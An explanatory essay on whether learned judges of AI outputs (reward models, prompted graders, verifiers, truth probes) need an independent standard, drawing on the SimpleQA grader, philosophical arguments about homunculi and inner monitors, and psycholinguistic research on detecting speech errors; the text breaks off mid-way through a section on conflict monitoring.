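# Can a learned judge of AI outputs tell right from wrong without an independent standard?

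## What a learned judge is, and four things "standard" can mean

A learned judge is a trained system that takes an AI model's output, usually together with the task, and returns a verdict or a score on how correct or how good the output is. Developers use such judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verdicts are now used to compare models, select training data, and provide the rewards from which other models learn. Models trained on these verdicts can therefore learn the judge's mistakes.

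One question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. One language model (a program trained on a large body of text to produce text) answers "Michio Sugeno". A second language model receives the question and the answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how the set was built and how a ChatGPT model marks the answers.

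In its barest form a judge is a function $J$ from a task $x$ and an output $y$ to a verdict $v$:

$$v = J(x, y)$$

The verdict may be a word, a number, a ranking of several outputs or a choice of the best one. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sort judges by these formats. Some judges also receive a marking guide or a reference answer. All of them count as learned judges as long as training, rather than a fixed rule, determines how they turn the input into a verdict. A line of code that looks for the string "Sugeno" does not count. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) call such a fixed check a gate and warn that its results can be consistent without being right. For example, the string check would pass the answer "It was certainly not Sugeno".

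### Four kinds of judge

A reward model returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a language model of 72 billion parameters, with one linear layer on top that turns its last internal state into the score. The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the preferred response a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 102 and 100, so we can't tell from a single score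 for "Michio Sugeno" whether the answer is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not as an absolute measure.

A language model can also judge without special training. Someone gives it a prompt that contains instructions, the question and one or more answers, and reads the verdict in the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, with instructions to be impartial and to ignore the length and order of the answers. The prompt may include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. The SimpleQA grader is a prompted judge with a reference answer.

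A trained verifier learns from outputs labelled "correct" or "incorrect". Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one that takes a school mathematics problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from another model and labelled each by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning was still labelled "correct". Later work uses the word "verifier" more loosely. In *CompassVerifier* (2025) it means a model that checks an answer against a known correct one, while for Afoud and Wu it means any separate component whose rejection the system must accept. This report uses the word as Cobbe and colleagues do.

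A probe works on something other than the text of the answer. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth off those numbers. The technique began in image recognition, and Azaria and Mitchell carried it over to the truth of statements in 2023, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The recipe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical. The experimenter runs labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model, records the activations $h$ at the last token (a word or piece of a word), subtracts their mean, and fits a list of weights $w$ so that

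$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The judge, in this case, is the probe together with the model that supplies the activations.

### What the word "standard" runs together

An old argument in the philosophy of mind suggests that a checker that sorts correct from incorrect outputs must already have a standard that it cannot supply itself, since an inner checker would need the very knowledge that the theory uses it to explain. People who deploy AI systems face a simpler form of this problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the use of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, observes that anyone who delegates judgment to an AI system must still establish that the AI's judgment is correct.

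"Standard" can mean at least four things in that question: what trained the judge (its training signal), what the judge compares the output with (its comparison target), what makes its verdict right (the correctness condition), and how anyone knows the judge is reliable (the evidence of reliability). This division is the report's own, though parts of it appear in the literature under other names.

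Most of the SimpleQA grader's training is remote from the task of grading. The grader is a ChatGPT model, and these models learn from a large body of text and then from people's ratings of responses. Wei and colleagues wrote instructions for the grader but describe no further training on marked answers. The ratings may not track truth either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a person who labels responses may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe other judges that learn from a stronger model's labels or from their own earlier judgments. Even accurate labels may leave open what the judge has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes. If every training label fits both the truth and the answer that the prompt prescribes, the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe detects.

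The grader's input includes the comparison target, the reference answer "Michio Sugeno", and its instructions define a correct answer as one that fully contains the reference without contradicting it. "Sugeno, and I think a colleague of his" would count as incorrect, with or without the hedge. The reference matters because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was not correct, so they could not count on a ChatGPT grader to produce the name unaided. Without the reference, the grader would have only what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict as a function of question, reference and candidate answer, and distinguish the reference from the answer that the judge model would give by itself. The two may conflict, and a judge given the reference may not base its verdict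 on it.

Some judges find a comparison target while judging. You et al. call a judge "agentic" if it carries out checks, such as retrieving a document or running a program, and uses the results to reach its verdict. Such a judge could look up a list of the award's recipients. A probe of the kind described above has no comparison target. It computes a weighted sum, and any standard reflected in the weights was introduced during training.

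In the example, the verdict "correct" is right because Sugeno did receive the award in 2010. The reference answer only records what somebody found out about that, and such records are sometimes wrong. Wei and colleagues found two reputable websites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and a question that asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, although it had shown the car in two different years. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which presents a smaller, revised set of the questions, gives incorrect ground truths as one reason for the revision. A grader that follows a wrong reference will mark a true answer wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write $y^h$ for the label that a human gave and $y^*$ for the true label, which is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. People commonly call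 both "ground truth". The usual accuracy score counts how often a judge's verdict equals $y^h$. For other tasks, such as choosing the better of two letters of condolence, it is less clear that there is a $y^*$ apart from what people would prefer.

A grader deserves trust only if there is evidence that it is reliable, and the evidence for SimpleQA's grader is modest. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand, 100 each marked "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and disagreed with the grader on two. They add that they did no formal study. The usual test of a judge is how well it agrees with human marks, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) bases its whole comparison of judges on this. For reward models, which don't return a verdict of right or wrong, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends other tests, such as how often the model ranks unseen pairs as people did.

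The reference answers need evidence too, and that evidence depends in part on the grader that uses them. To estimate how many references were wrong, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of these answers incorrect. The researchers checked all 56 by hand and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to the person's mistakes, which left 28 real problems with the data, or about 3%. They note that this estimate holds only if the grader was right to accept the other 944 answers.

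Someone who argues that a judge "needs a standard" can switch between these senses without anyone noticing. A verdict about the award can be true or false only if there is a fact about who received it. But it doesn't follow that the judge has that fact in its input or that it learned from labelled examples. The judge's verdicts can also be right before anyone has tested it, though without a test nobody has much reason to rely on them.

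### Independence as a matter of degree

An independent standard determines or shows which outputs are correct without depending on the judge's verdicts. In practice, nearly every standard depends partly on them.

Suppose first that the model that answered "Michio Sugeno" also marks the answer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common method for this, known as P(True). A prompt presents the statement and offers A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and the score is $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. If the model learned the wrong winner in training, the mistake will probably affect both the answer and the verdict, because the same weights produce both. Afoud and Wu argue on these grounds that a model is least reliable as a judge exactly where it is least reliable at the task. Some independence may remain, since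 recognising a name is a different task from recalling one.

A model from another company has different weights and will make different random errors, but it has probably learned from much of the same text, so errors in that text can reach both models. Answer keys may contain the same errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in one of its question sets because models have likely been trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is also among the sources for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions. If a Wikipedia page contained an error, the answering model, the judge and the key could all repeat it. SimpleQA's builders reduced this risk by keeping only questions with sources from two different websites, but some risk remains because websites copy from one another.

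Of the four kinds of standard, a measurement of the world is the most independent of the judge. For the temperature of the water in a tank, it is a thermometer reading. For the award, the nearest equivalent is the awarding body's own record of who received it. Neither depends on what a language model learned from text. An independent standard can still be inaccurate, as when a thermometer reads three degrees high. But its errors have different causes from the judge's, so a mistake by the judge has some chance of showing up as a disagreement between the two.

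By this measure, the SimpleQA references fall in the middle. People wrote them using web pages, and a second person answered each question without seeing the first answer. But a ChatGPT classifier decided whether the two answers matched, and therefore which questions stayed in the set.

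## The regress argument against inner monitors, and the reply that divides the monitor into simpler parts

Philosophers make two arguments against inner checkers. The first is that a theory doesn't explain an ability if it attributes that ability to an inner agent that has the same ability. The second is that a checker is unnecessary if it has the right answer and can't work if it doesn't. People often treat these as one argument, but the best-known reply answers only the first.

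### The explanatory regress

Vision is the simplest case. Light forms an image on the retina at the back of the eye, and signals travel from there to the brain. If we explain sight by saying that something in the brain then looks at the resulting picture, we still have to explain how that inner viewer sees, and the obvious answer puts a smaller viewer inside it. Philosophers call the inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Nizami (2017) notes in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that Descartes warned against this kind of explanation. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site on cybernetics, compares it to a cake recipe that lists cake as an ingredient.

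The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its classic form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that whenever someone acts intelligently, an earlier inner act of considering some rule or principle has steered the action. On this view a chess player who makes a good exchange must first have considered a maxim about when to exchange pieces. But people can also consider maxims well or badly. The player may think of an irrelevant one, or apply a good one at the wrong moment. Ryle's argument runs roughly as follows:

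1. An act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of considering what to do steered it, and the person performed that earlier act intelligently.
2. So every intelligent act requires an earlier intelligent act, which requires another before it, without end.
3. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before making a move.
4. People do sometimes act intelligently.
5. So premise 1 is false.

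Ryle concluded that some acts are intelligent without any deliberation behind them, and that theorising is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly. His conclusion allows that people sometimes think before they act.

Anthony Kenny's essay "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971) gave the fallacy its name, though he defined it by the misuse of words and not by the regress. Kenny began from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. He then applied the name "homunculus fallacy" to the careless use of such words for things that are not enough like human beings, such as brains and electrical systems. Other people defended the usage as a harmless teaching device. Kenny thought it dangerous, because it leads to bad arguments: a scientist who has written that the brain "sees" the retinal image may believe that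 he has explained seeing. The bad argument, and what is wrong with it, can be put in a general form, where A is any ability such as seeing, understanding or recognising mistakes:

1. According to the theory, a person can do A because an agent inside the person does A.
2. The theory has no other account of how anything does A.
3. So the inner agent's ability either stays unexplained or requires a further agent inside it, about which the same question arises.
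4. So the theory does not explain how anything comes to be able to do A.

An inner monitor, a part of a mind or model that is said to check what the rest produces, is easy to criticise as an explanation. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people avoid mistakes because a part of the mind recognises mistakes and stops them. Until the psychologist can say how that part recognises mistakes, the proposal has only assigned the ability to a part of the mind without explaining it.

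### When a regress does damage

An endless series doesn't by itself count against a theory. If it is true that snow is white, then it is also true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever, but the first truth doesn't depend on the others. Philosophers call a regress vicious when it makes a theory impossible or hard to believe, or prevents the theory from explaining what it was supposed to explain.

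Ryle's regress makes the legend impossible to satisfy, because each act of considering has to be over before the next can start. Other regresses involve no contradiction but conflict with known facts. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, every chicken could in principle have come from an egg and every egg from a chicken, going back forever. We know this didn't happen because the Earth was once dust and gas.

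The homunculus regress is vicious in a third way, which the old story of the turtles illustrates. "It rests on a giant turtle" is a false answer to the question of why the Earth doesn't fall, but it is still an answer. It doesn't explain why anything at all stays up, because the turtle has to stay up too, and adding more turtles doesn't help. The explanation fails with the first turtle, and the infinite series results from that failure rather than causing it. A theory with a single unexplained homunculus therefore already has the same problem.

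Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, draws the same distinction for minds. If surgeons opened someone's skull and found a panel of clever little men connected to the eyes and limbs, the discovery would explain, among other things, how this person avoids walking into walls. Sober therefore thinks the trouble with such stories is that their startling claims are false, not that they are trivial. He adds an example from Richard Rorty, in which an organism may be able to digest its food because a parasite in its gut can digest it. The parasite doesn't explain what digestion is, because that explanation would have to say what the host and the parasite have in common. In Sober's terms, a clever homunculus can explain a token (one event of seeing) but not the type (seeing in general).

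The same distinction applies to AI judges. Saying that an answer is probably right because a good judge passed it can be a sound explanation of one case. But it doesn't explain how any model comes to tell right answers from wrong ones, and adding a second judge to check the first doesn't explain that either.

### The checker's dilemma

The second argument needs no series at all. Psychologists meet it in theories of speech that give speakers an inner monitor for slips of the tongue, but it applies to checkers of every kind:

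1. A monitor that examines an output either has the right answer or lacks it.
2. If it has the right answer, then the system to which it belongs had the right answer too, and should have produced it in the first place.
3. If it lacks the right answer, it has nothing by which to tell a wrong output from a right one.
4. So a monitor is either superfluous or powerless.

This argument is about whether checking can work, while the regress is about whether a theory explains anything, and solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. A teacher who marks a test with an answer key avoids the dilemma because she has the right answers, which her pupils failed to produce because they had no key. But we would still need to explain how she reads a pupil's handwriting and recognizes that the answer matches the key.

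The opposite case is a scale on a packing line that rejects every box under 500 grams. Nobody thinks the scale has an intelligent monitor inside it. We can still ask where the 500-gram standard came from and why the filling machine underfilled some boxes if the factory already had that standard. These questions are easy to answer, since a manager set the figure and the filling machine doesn't weigh anything, but the answers are facts about the factory that we couldn't learn by taking the scale apart.

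Premise 2 is doubtful because it assumes that information available to one part of a system is available to every other part. The SimpleQA grader has "Michio Sugeno" in its prompt and the model that answers the question does not, so the grader can have the right name when the model gets it wrong. Even inside a single system, the part that produces an output may have to finish before the information arrives, or may have no connection to the place where it is stored. Premise 3 is harder to assess, because it depends on whether a wrong answer can be detected without the right one.

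### Dividing the homunculus

The main reply to the explanatory regress is that a person may contain agents of a sort, but these agents need not have the ability that the theory is meant to explain. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued this in a 1961 essay in defence of homunculi. He wrote that a regress follows only "if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted by Nizami). If some of the work happens elsewhere, the homunculus has less to do than the whole person. Attneave even allowed one homunculus inside another, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next one lacked. He suggested that for any given behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, based on activity in receptors and other neurons.

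Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, made a related argument in 1968 using a deliberately silly theory of how people tie their shoes, in which a little man in the head looks up the instructions in a rulebook and follows them. Figdor explains in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that Fodor treated the little man as a temporary stand-in for a set of instructions. A theorist may use him as long as the finished instructions leave no psychological step unanalysed. An instruction such as "pull the left lace over the right" might be acceptable once somebody has spelled out the movements, but "tie the knot" would not be.

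The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this reply. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, says that psychology must explain intelligence, but not in terms of intelligence. His book *Brainstorms* (1978) describes how a programmer might meet this requirement, in a passage that Gessell and De Brigard (2018) reproduce at length in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. The programmer wants a computer that understands questions in English. The first design divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, which Dennett calls "homunculi with a vengeance". The programmer then divides each of these into smaller and less clever homunculi, until the only jobs left are about as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

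Dennett calls this last step "discharging" the homunculi. His test is whether the program works. If it does, no homunculi can be left, because a computer can't run a step that consists only of the instruction "understand the question".

William Lycan, another philosopher, named the strategy homuncular functionalism and described the inner agents as a team whose members are "more specialized and less talented" than the person. Figdor finds three conditions in this literature. The parts must do something different from the whole, their work must be simpler, and the division must continue until the smallest parts need no intelligence.

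These conditions exclude many explanations that sound like progress. Suppose someone divides the judging of an answer into three jobs: understanding the answer, knowing the truth, and comparing the two. Each job is narrower than judging, but the first two require about as much intelligence as the original task. Unless someone analyses those two further, the theory has replaced one homunculus with three.

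### A spelling checker taken to the bottom

A program that underlines misspelled words will mark "recieved" in the sentence "The judge recieved the letter", so from the outside it seems to know how to spell. Inside, a splitter cuts the text at the spaces, a searcher looks for each piece in a stored list of words, and a marker underlines any piece the searcher doesn't find. The splitter and the marker are trivial, so any knowledge of spelling the program has must be in the searcher and the list.

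Suppose the list has 100,000 words in alphabetical order. The searcher passes "recieved" and the list's middle word to a comparer, which returns "earlier", "later" or "same". If the result is "earlier", the searcher discards the second half of the list, and if it is "later", it discards the first half. It then repeats this with the remaining words. The searcher never needs more than 17 comparisons, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, which is more than 100,000. If it runs out of entries without a "same", the word isn't on the list. The searcher needs no information about what a word is, and could handle a list of spare-part numbers in the same way.

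The comparer checks two words one letter at a time, from the left. In "recieved" and "received", the first three letters match, but the fourth is i in one and e in the other. Computers store letters as numbers, and in the common ASCII code i is 105 and e is 101. So the comparer only has to pick the larger of two numbers, the same task at which Dennett's own example stops.

We can divide the comparison further by writing the numbers in binary, where 105 is 1101001 and 101 is 1100101. A circuit compares the digits from the left. The first three pairs match, and in the fourth 105 has a 1 and 101 has a 0, so 105 is larger. The circuit can detect this difference with an exclusive-or gate, a few transistors arranged so that the output voltage is high exactly when the two inputs differ. The gate needs no smaller gate inside it to do this, because the way the transistors are connected is enough.

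So the regress ends after a few levels. Simpler parts and the way they work together explain each level, and none of the parts at the lowest level can spell.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still considers his account basically right but regrets the words "committee" and "machine". He had pictured the lowest homunculi as obedient clerks. He now thinks that neurons compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he stopped the "finite regress" at least one step too early. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he looks for the mechanical parts inside the neuron, among its proteins and microtubules.

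Gessell and De Brigard think this change causes more trouble than Dennett admits. The original plan was to divide mental abilities into parts until they were simple enough for neurons to carry out. If neurons have to be described in terms of goals, the levels psychologists find working down from mental abilities may not match those neuroscientists find working up from cells.

A learned judge has a gap of this kind too, although its lowest level is not in doubt. A neural network computes its output by arithmetic on stored numbers, so it passes Dennett's test for undischarged homunculi. But training determined those numbers, and no programmer drew up a chart of searchers and comparers, the middle levels that made the spelling checker intelligible. We can know that a reward model works by arithmetic, and so needs no homunculus, and still know very little about how it tells a good answer from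 a bad one.

### Objections to the reply

Nizami rejects this strategy, arguing that a homunculus is by definition as capable as its host, so Attneave and Dennett have redefined the homunculus without getting rid of it. He adds that neurons lie next to one another, not inside one another, so they can't form a nest of homunculi. The first objection is mostly about a word, since Attneave and Dennett could agree that their stupid homunculi are not homunculi in the old sense, which is the kind they want to do without. The second confuses location with organisation. The comparer belongs to the searcher because the search includes the comparisons, wherever the circuits lie on the chip. Nizami considers this kind of organisation, using the example of an army's chain of command, but he thinks it can't replace the original nesting.

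He takes a better argument from Joseph Margolis, who reviewed Dennett's book in 1980. Margolis held that even the stupid homunculi are nowhere near free of purpose or meaning. Dennett says his simplest homunculi only have to remember whether to say yes or no when asked, but anything that can do that apparently understands when it has been asked something. On this view, each division makes the homunculi less intelligent, but no division removes their intelligence entirely. The spelling checker example suggests an answer. At the level of the gate, "says yes" is shorthand for "has a high output voltage", and we lose nothing by dropping the shorthand.

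#### Searle: who reads the symbols?

John Searle doubts that we can drop it so easily. His Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, in which a person runs a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese, was about whether a program is enough for a mind. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* asks instead whether anything in the brain computes at all. In Preston's reconstruction of the argument, computation consists, by definition, of operations on symbols according to their form, or syntax. Whether a physical state is a symbol depends on an observer who treats it as one, so whether a thing computes depends on an observer too. *Searle's Argument*, an outline of the paper, quotes his summary that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics".

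The exclusive-or gate shows what he means. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and on that reading the gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ. But they could just as well read high as 0 and low as 1, and then the same gate outputs 1 when its inputs match. So the voltages alone don't determine whether the gate detects difference or sameness.

So somebody has to choose a reading, and if the computer is the brain, the only candidate seems to be another little man, or homunculus. Searle writes in a later book, quoted by Nizami: "Without the homunculus, there is no computation, just an electronic circuit."

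One reply is that the causes don't depend on how we label the voltages. Under any labeling, the circuits explain why a line appears under "recieved" and not under "judge". Preston reports that Searle was not impressed by attempts to restrict what counts as computation, because he thought syntax would remain relative to an observer under any restriction. Even if he was right, a defender of decomposition can give up the word "symbol" at the bottom level and still explain the underlining using only voltages and connections.

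Dennett's more radical reply is to deny the contrast Searle relies on, between artefacts, which have only the meaning we give them, and human minds, which have meaning of their own. He makes fun of the idea that people are "Unmeant Meaners". If nobody's thoughts have meaning of their own, it is no objection that a brain lacks it. This is a lot to accept to save a theory of inner agents, and even Fodor, whom Dennett had assumed to be on his side, agreed with Searle that human minds have such meaning.

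The objection matters less for AI judges, because they have users. A letter in The New York Review of Books argues that theories of the brain as a computer commit the homunculus fallacy, but grants that the description "works fine for commercial computers". People design, program and buy those machines to compute with them. In the same way, the people who built the SimpleQA grader decided which of its outputs would count as "correct", so the grader doesn't need an inner reader to interpret them. But then the grader's circuits alone don't determine what its verdicts are about.

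#### Bennett and Hacker: can a part judge anything?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argue that words such as "sees", "remembers" and "decides" make sense only when applied to a whole human being or animal, so a sentence such as "the brain decides" is nonsense rather than false. They call applying such words to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Their objection is closely related to Kenny's. If they are right, Dennett's programmer goes wrong at the first step, because it makes no sense to speak of a "rememberer" inside a person.

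According to Figdor, Dennett answers that parts have these abilities only in a reduced form, which he calls "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo". Figdor thinks Dennett concedes too much. If a defender of the strategy can always reply that a part's memory isn't real memory, no finding about parts could count against the theory.

Figdor prefers to drop the ban on shared abilities. Planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei all rotate in the same sense of the word, and physicists have equations that show when a thing is rotating. She argues that psychologists are beginning to have such equations for mental abilities. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a mathematical model of learning by prediction, based on data from animals, and suggested that it might also describe groups of neurons. Two decades later Suri and Schultz used the model in a simulation of real neural activity. If the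 same equations describe the animal and the neurons, Figdor sees no reason to say that only the animal predicts.

Bennett and Hacker are unlikely to accept evidence of this kind. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they say that they offer no empirical theories and aim only to clarify the concepts scientists use. On that view, a successful model of neurons doesn't show that neurons predict, because the question was what "predict" means. Figdor's best response is probably that words acquire new uses as a science develops, and that nobody can rule out such a change in advance.

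AI researchers don't need to settle whether only persons can judge. If only persons can, "learned judge" is a figure of speech for a program that prints the word "correct" after some answers and not others. The SimpleQA researchers could still compare the printed words with their own marks.

### What the parts leave open

If we replace "received" with "recieved" in the spelling checker's list, the splitter, the searcher, the comparer and the gates all work as they did before, but the program now underlines the correct spelling and accepts the misspelling. We can still explain its verdicts just as completely, level by level, down to the voltages, but we can't learn from that explanation that the new verdicts are wrong. They are wrong because people who write English spell the word "received".

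Dennett's test doesn't help here either. A working program shows that none of its steps depends on a hidden intelligent agent, but the program with the altered list runs as smoothly as the original.

A defender of decomposition could answer that the list was never part of the mechanism, and that someone who compiled it properly would have written "received". That is true, but it means that the correctness of the verdicts came from the list. Dividing the program into parts explains how it uses the list it compares against, but we still have to assume that the list is a good one.

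A better list does not always solve the problem. A program with a British list underlines "color" in an American's letter, although every part of it has worked and every entry in its list is an accepted spelling. Whether the underline is a mistake depends on which spelling the writer was trying to follow. If the writer types "The judge red the letter", the program accepts "red" because it is a word. That verdict is right if the program is supposed to check whether the string is on the list, but wrong if it is supposed to check whether the writer spelled the intended word correctly. The circuits are the same in both cases, so something besides the circuits must determine what the program was supposed to check. Philosophers who write about rule-following ask more generally what makes one way of continuing a pattern correct and another a mistake.

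The same holds for a judge whose inner workings are far more complicated. Suppose researchers could one day trace every step by which the SimpleQA grader marks an answer about Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve as incorrect. They would know why the grader gave that verdict, including how it used the date in the reference answer. They would still have to find out when Nixon retired to know whether the verdict was right.

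## Detecting an error without having the right answer

People catch many of their own slips of the tongue. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) reports that speakers revise about one in ten utterances, and that in one collection of slips they corrected 70 to 80% of sound errors and 50 to 63% of wrong words. Some corrections come very fast, as when one speaker had said only "v–" before switching to "horizontal". Hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds, but many interruptions come after only about 140, so speakers apparently detect some errors before they could have heard them. Psychologists have proposed several inner monitors that could do this. Each proposal faces the checker's dilemma, in which a monitor seems unnecessary if it has the right word and unable to detect errors if it doesn't.

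### Comparing speech with a target

To name a picture of a cat, a speaker has to settle on a meaning, then a word, then the sounds of the word, and then the movements of the mouth. In 1980 John Laver proposed that each of these levels has its own monitor, which compares the level's output with its target. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) reviews three objections. Two came from the psychologist Willem Levelt, who pointed out that speakers have no conscious access to the intermediate levels, and that the theory adds a set of monitors that only inspect. The third is the checker's dilemma again. If the word level already has "cat" as its target, in the same form as its output, why did it produce "dog"?

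This third objection is weaker than it looks. A typist copying a letter has the right text in front of her and still hits wrong keys, and she can find her mistakes by checking her page against the original. But her original is separate from what she types, while Laver's theory needs a second copy of the word "cat" inside the level that is supposed to choose the word. The theory doesn't explain why the choice didn't simply follow that copy.

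Levelt's own theory, the perceptual loop, avoids the second copy. He proposed in 1983 that speakers check their speech with the same system they use to understand other people. This system receives the speaker's words twice, first as planned speech and then through the ears. It works out what the words mean, and the speaker compares this with the intended message. No extra monitor is necessary, because everybody needs a comprehension system anyway. The standard is the intended meaning, which a speaker can have without having found the right word. Someone who wants to mention a cat and says "dog" can notice that "dog" means the wrong animal.

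There is good evidence that speakers have some kind of inner check. When experimenters played noise loud enough to stop speakers hearing themselves, they still detected their errors, and did so faster than without the noise. In other experiments, people read word pairs such as "tool kits", where swapping the first sounds produces an obscenity. They made fewer obscene slips than harmless ones, but their skin showed a stronger stress response to the risky pairs even when they said the words correctly. Both results fit an inner loop, though other inner monitors could also explain them.

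Donald MacKay, a psychologist with a rival theory, criticized the perceptual loop in 1992. He argued that comprehension starts from the sound of a word, and nothing is wrong with the sound of "table" when the speaker meant "chair". Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, replied that listeners also start from sound. If a speaker points at a chair and says "table", the listener will probably notice that the word's meaning doesn't fit, and the speaker can detect the mismatch in the same way.

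That reply works for wrong words, but MacKay also asked how the comprehension system recognises departures from the standards of the language, such as bad grammar. Levelt conceded that he had never worked out a detailed account of this, except for badly formed compound words, and that as far as he knew nobody else had either. So the perceptual loop explains how speakers could use an ability they already have as listeners, but it doesn't fully explain the ability itself.

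The two theories were also hard to test against each other. MacKay inferred from the perceptual loop theory that speakers who misheard themselves should sometimes "correct" a word that was already right by saying it again. Levelt accepted the prediction and remembered doing this himself, but people who collected slips of the tongue had apparently never looked for such cases.

### Are verification rules homunculi?

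The comparison is the least developed part of the perceptual loop. Ardi Roelofs, who worked with Levelt, specified it in a computer model called WEAVER++. Roelofs explains in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that the planned sounds of a word activate the corresponding sounds in the comprehension system, which then recognises a word. An if-then rule checks whether the recognised word matches the concept the speaker selected. Other rules compare sounds with the selected word form.

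Santiago and MacKay objected to an earlier version of this model in 1999. Nozari reports that they called its verification processes sophisticated homunculi. She agrees, and thinks that separate rules for each level of speech make the problem worse.

The charge fails if taken literally, because WEAVER++ runs on a computer and so passes Dennett's test. Roelofs also mentions a related model, by Kröger and colleagues, that implements such rules with about 500,000 simulated neurons. But the programmers decided which word goes with which concept and what counts as a mismatch, so running the program doesn't explain how a speaker comes to have those rules.

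Nozari makes a better argument, that the rules are unnecessary if speakers can detect errors without them. She also doubts that anything would trigger the rules, since people speak to communicate rather than to find their own mistakes.

Nozari's other argument is that a comparison needs two separate representations. Speech sounds have two. In Gregory Hickok's model, choosing a word activates both its expected sound and a plan for moving the mouth, and the plan then suppresses the sound that belongs to it. If the plan is wrong, it suppresses the wrong sound, and the right one stays active as an error signal. Both representations are needed, because the expected sound doesn't by itself move the tongue. For whole words, however, she knows of no evidence that people have one set for speaking and another for understanding, so a monitor has nothing separate to compare the chosen word with.

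This is a stronger objection to comparing one word with another than to Roelofs's example, in which the rule compares a word with a concept. Nozari and Roelofs also disagree about which monitors to call comprehension-based. Nozari holds that a true comprehension-based monitor works consciously and deliberately, and that Roelofs's model therefore isn't one. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, answers that such a monitor is defined by its use of the comprehension system.

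### Conflict as a sign of error

Nozari compares a monitor with no target response to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any information about what a fire is. MacKay had similarly suggested in 1992 that a system that usually settles into familiar patterns could treat an unfamiliar one as a sign of trouble. Conflict monitoring makes the idea precise by measuring how strongly a system activates incompatible responses at the same time.

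The usual measure comes from a 2001 model by Botvinick and colleagues. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, write it as

$$\text{conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i \, a_j \, w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two competing responses and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. Competitors inhibit each other, so the weight is negative and the minus sign makes the result positive. A response with an activation below zero counts as inactive. With only two competitors, conflict is the product of their activations multiplied by the strength of the inhibition, which we can set to 1 for simplicity.

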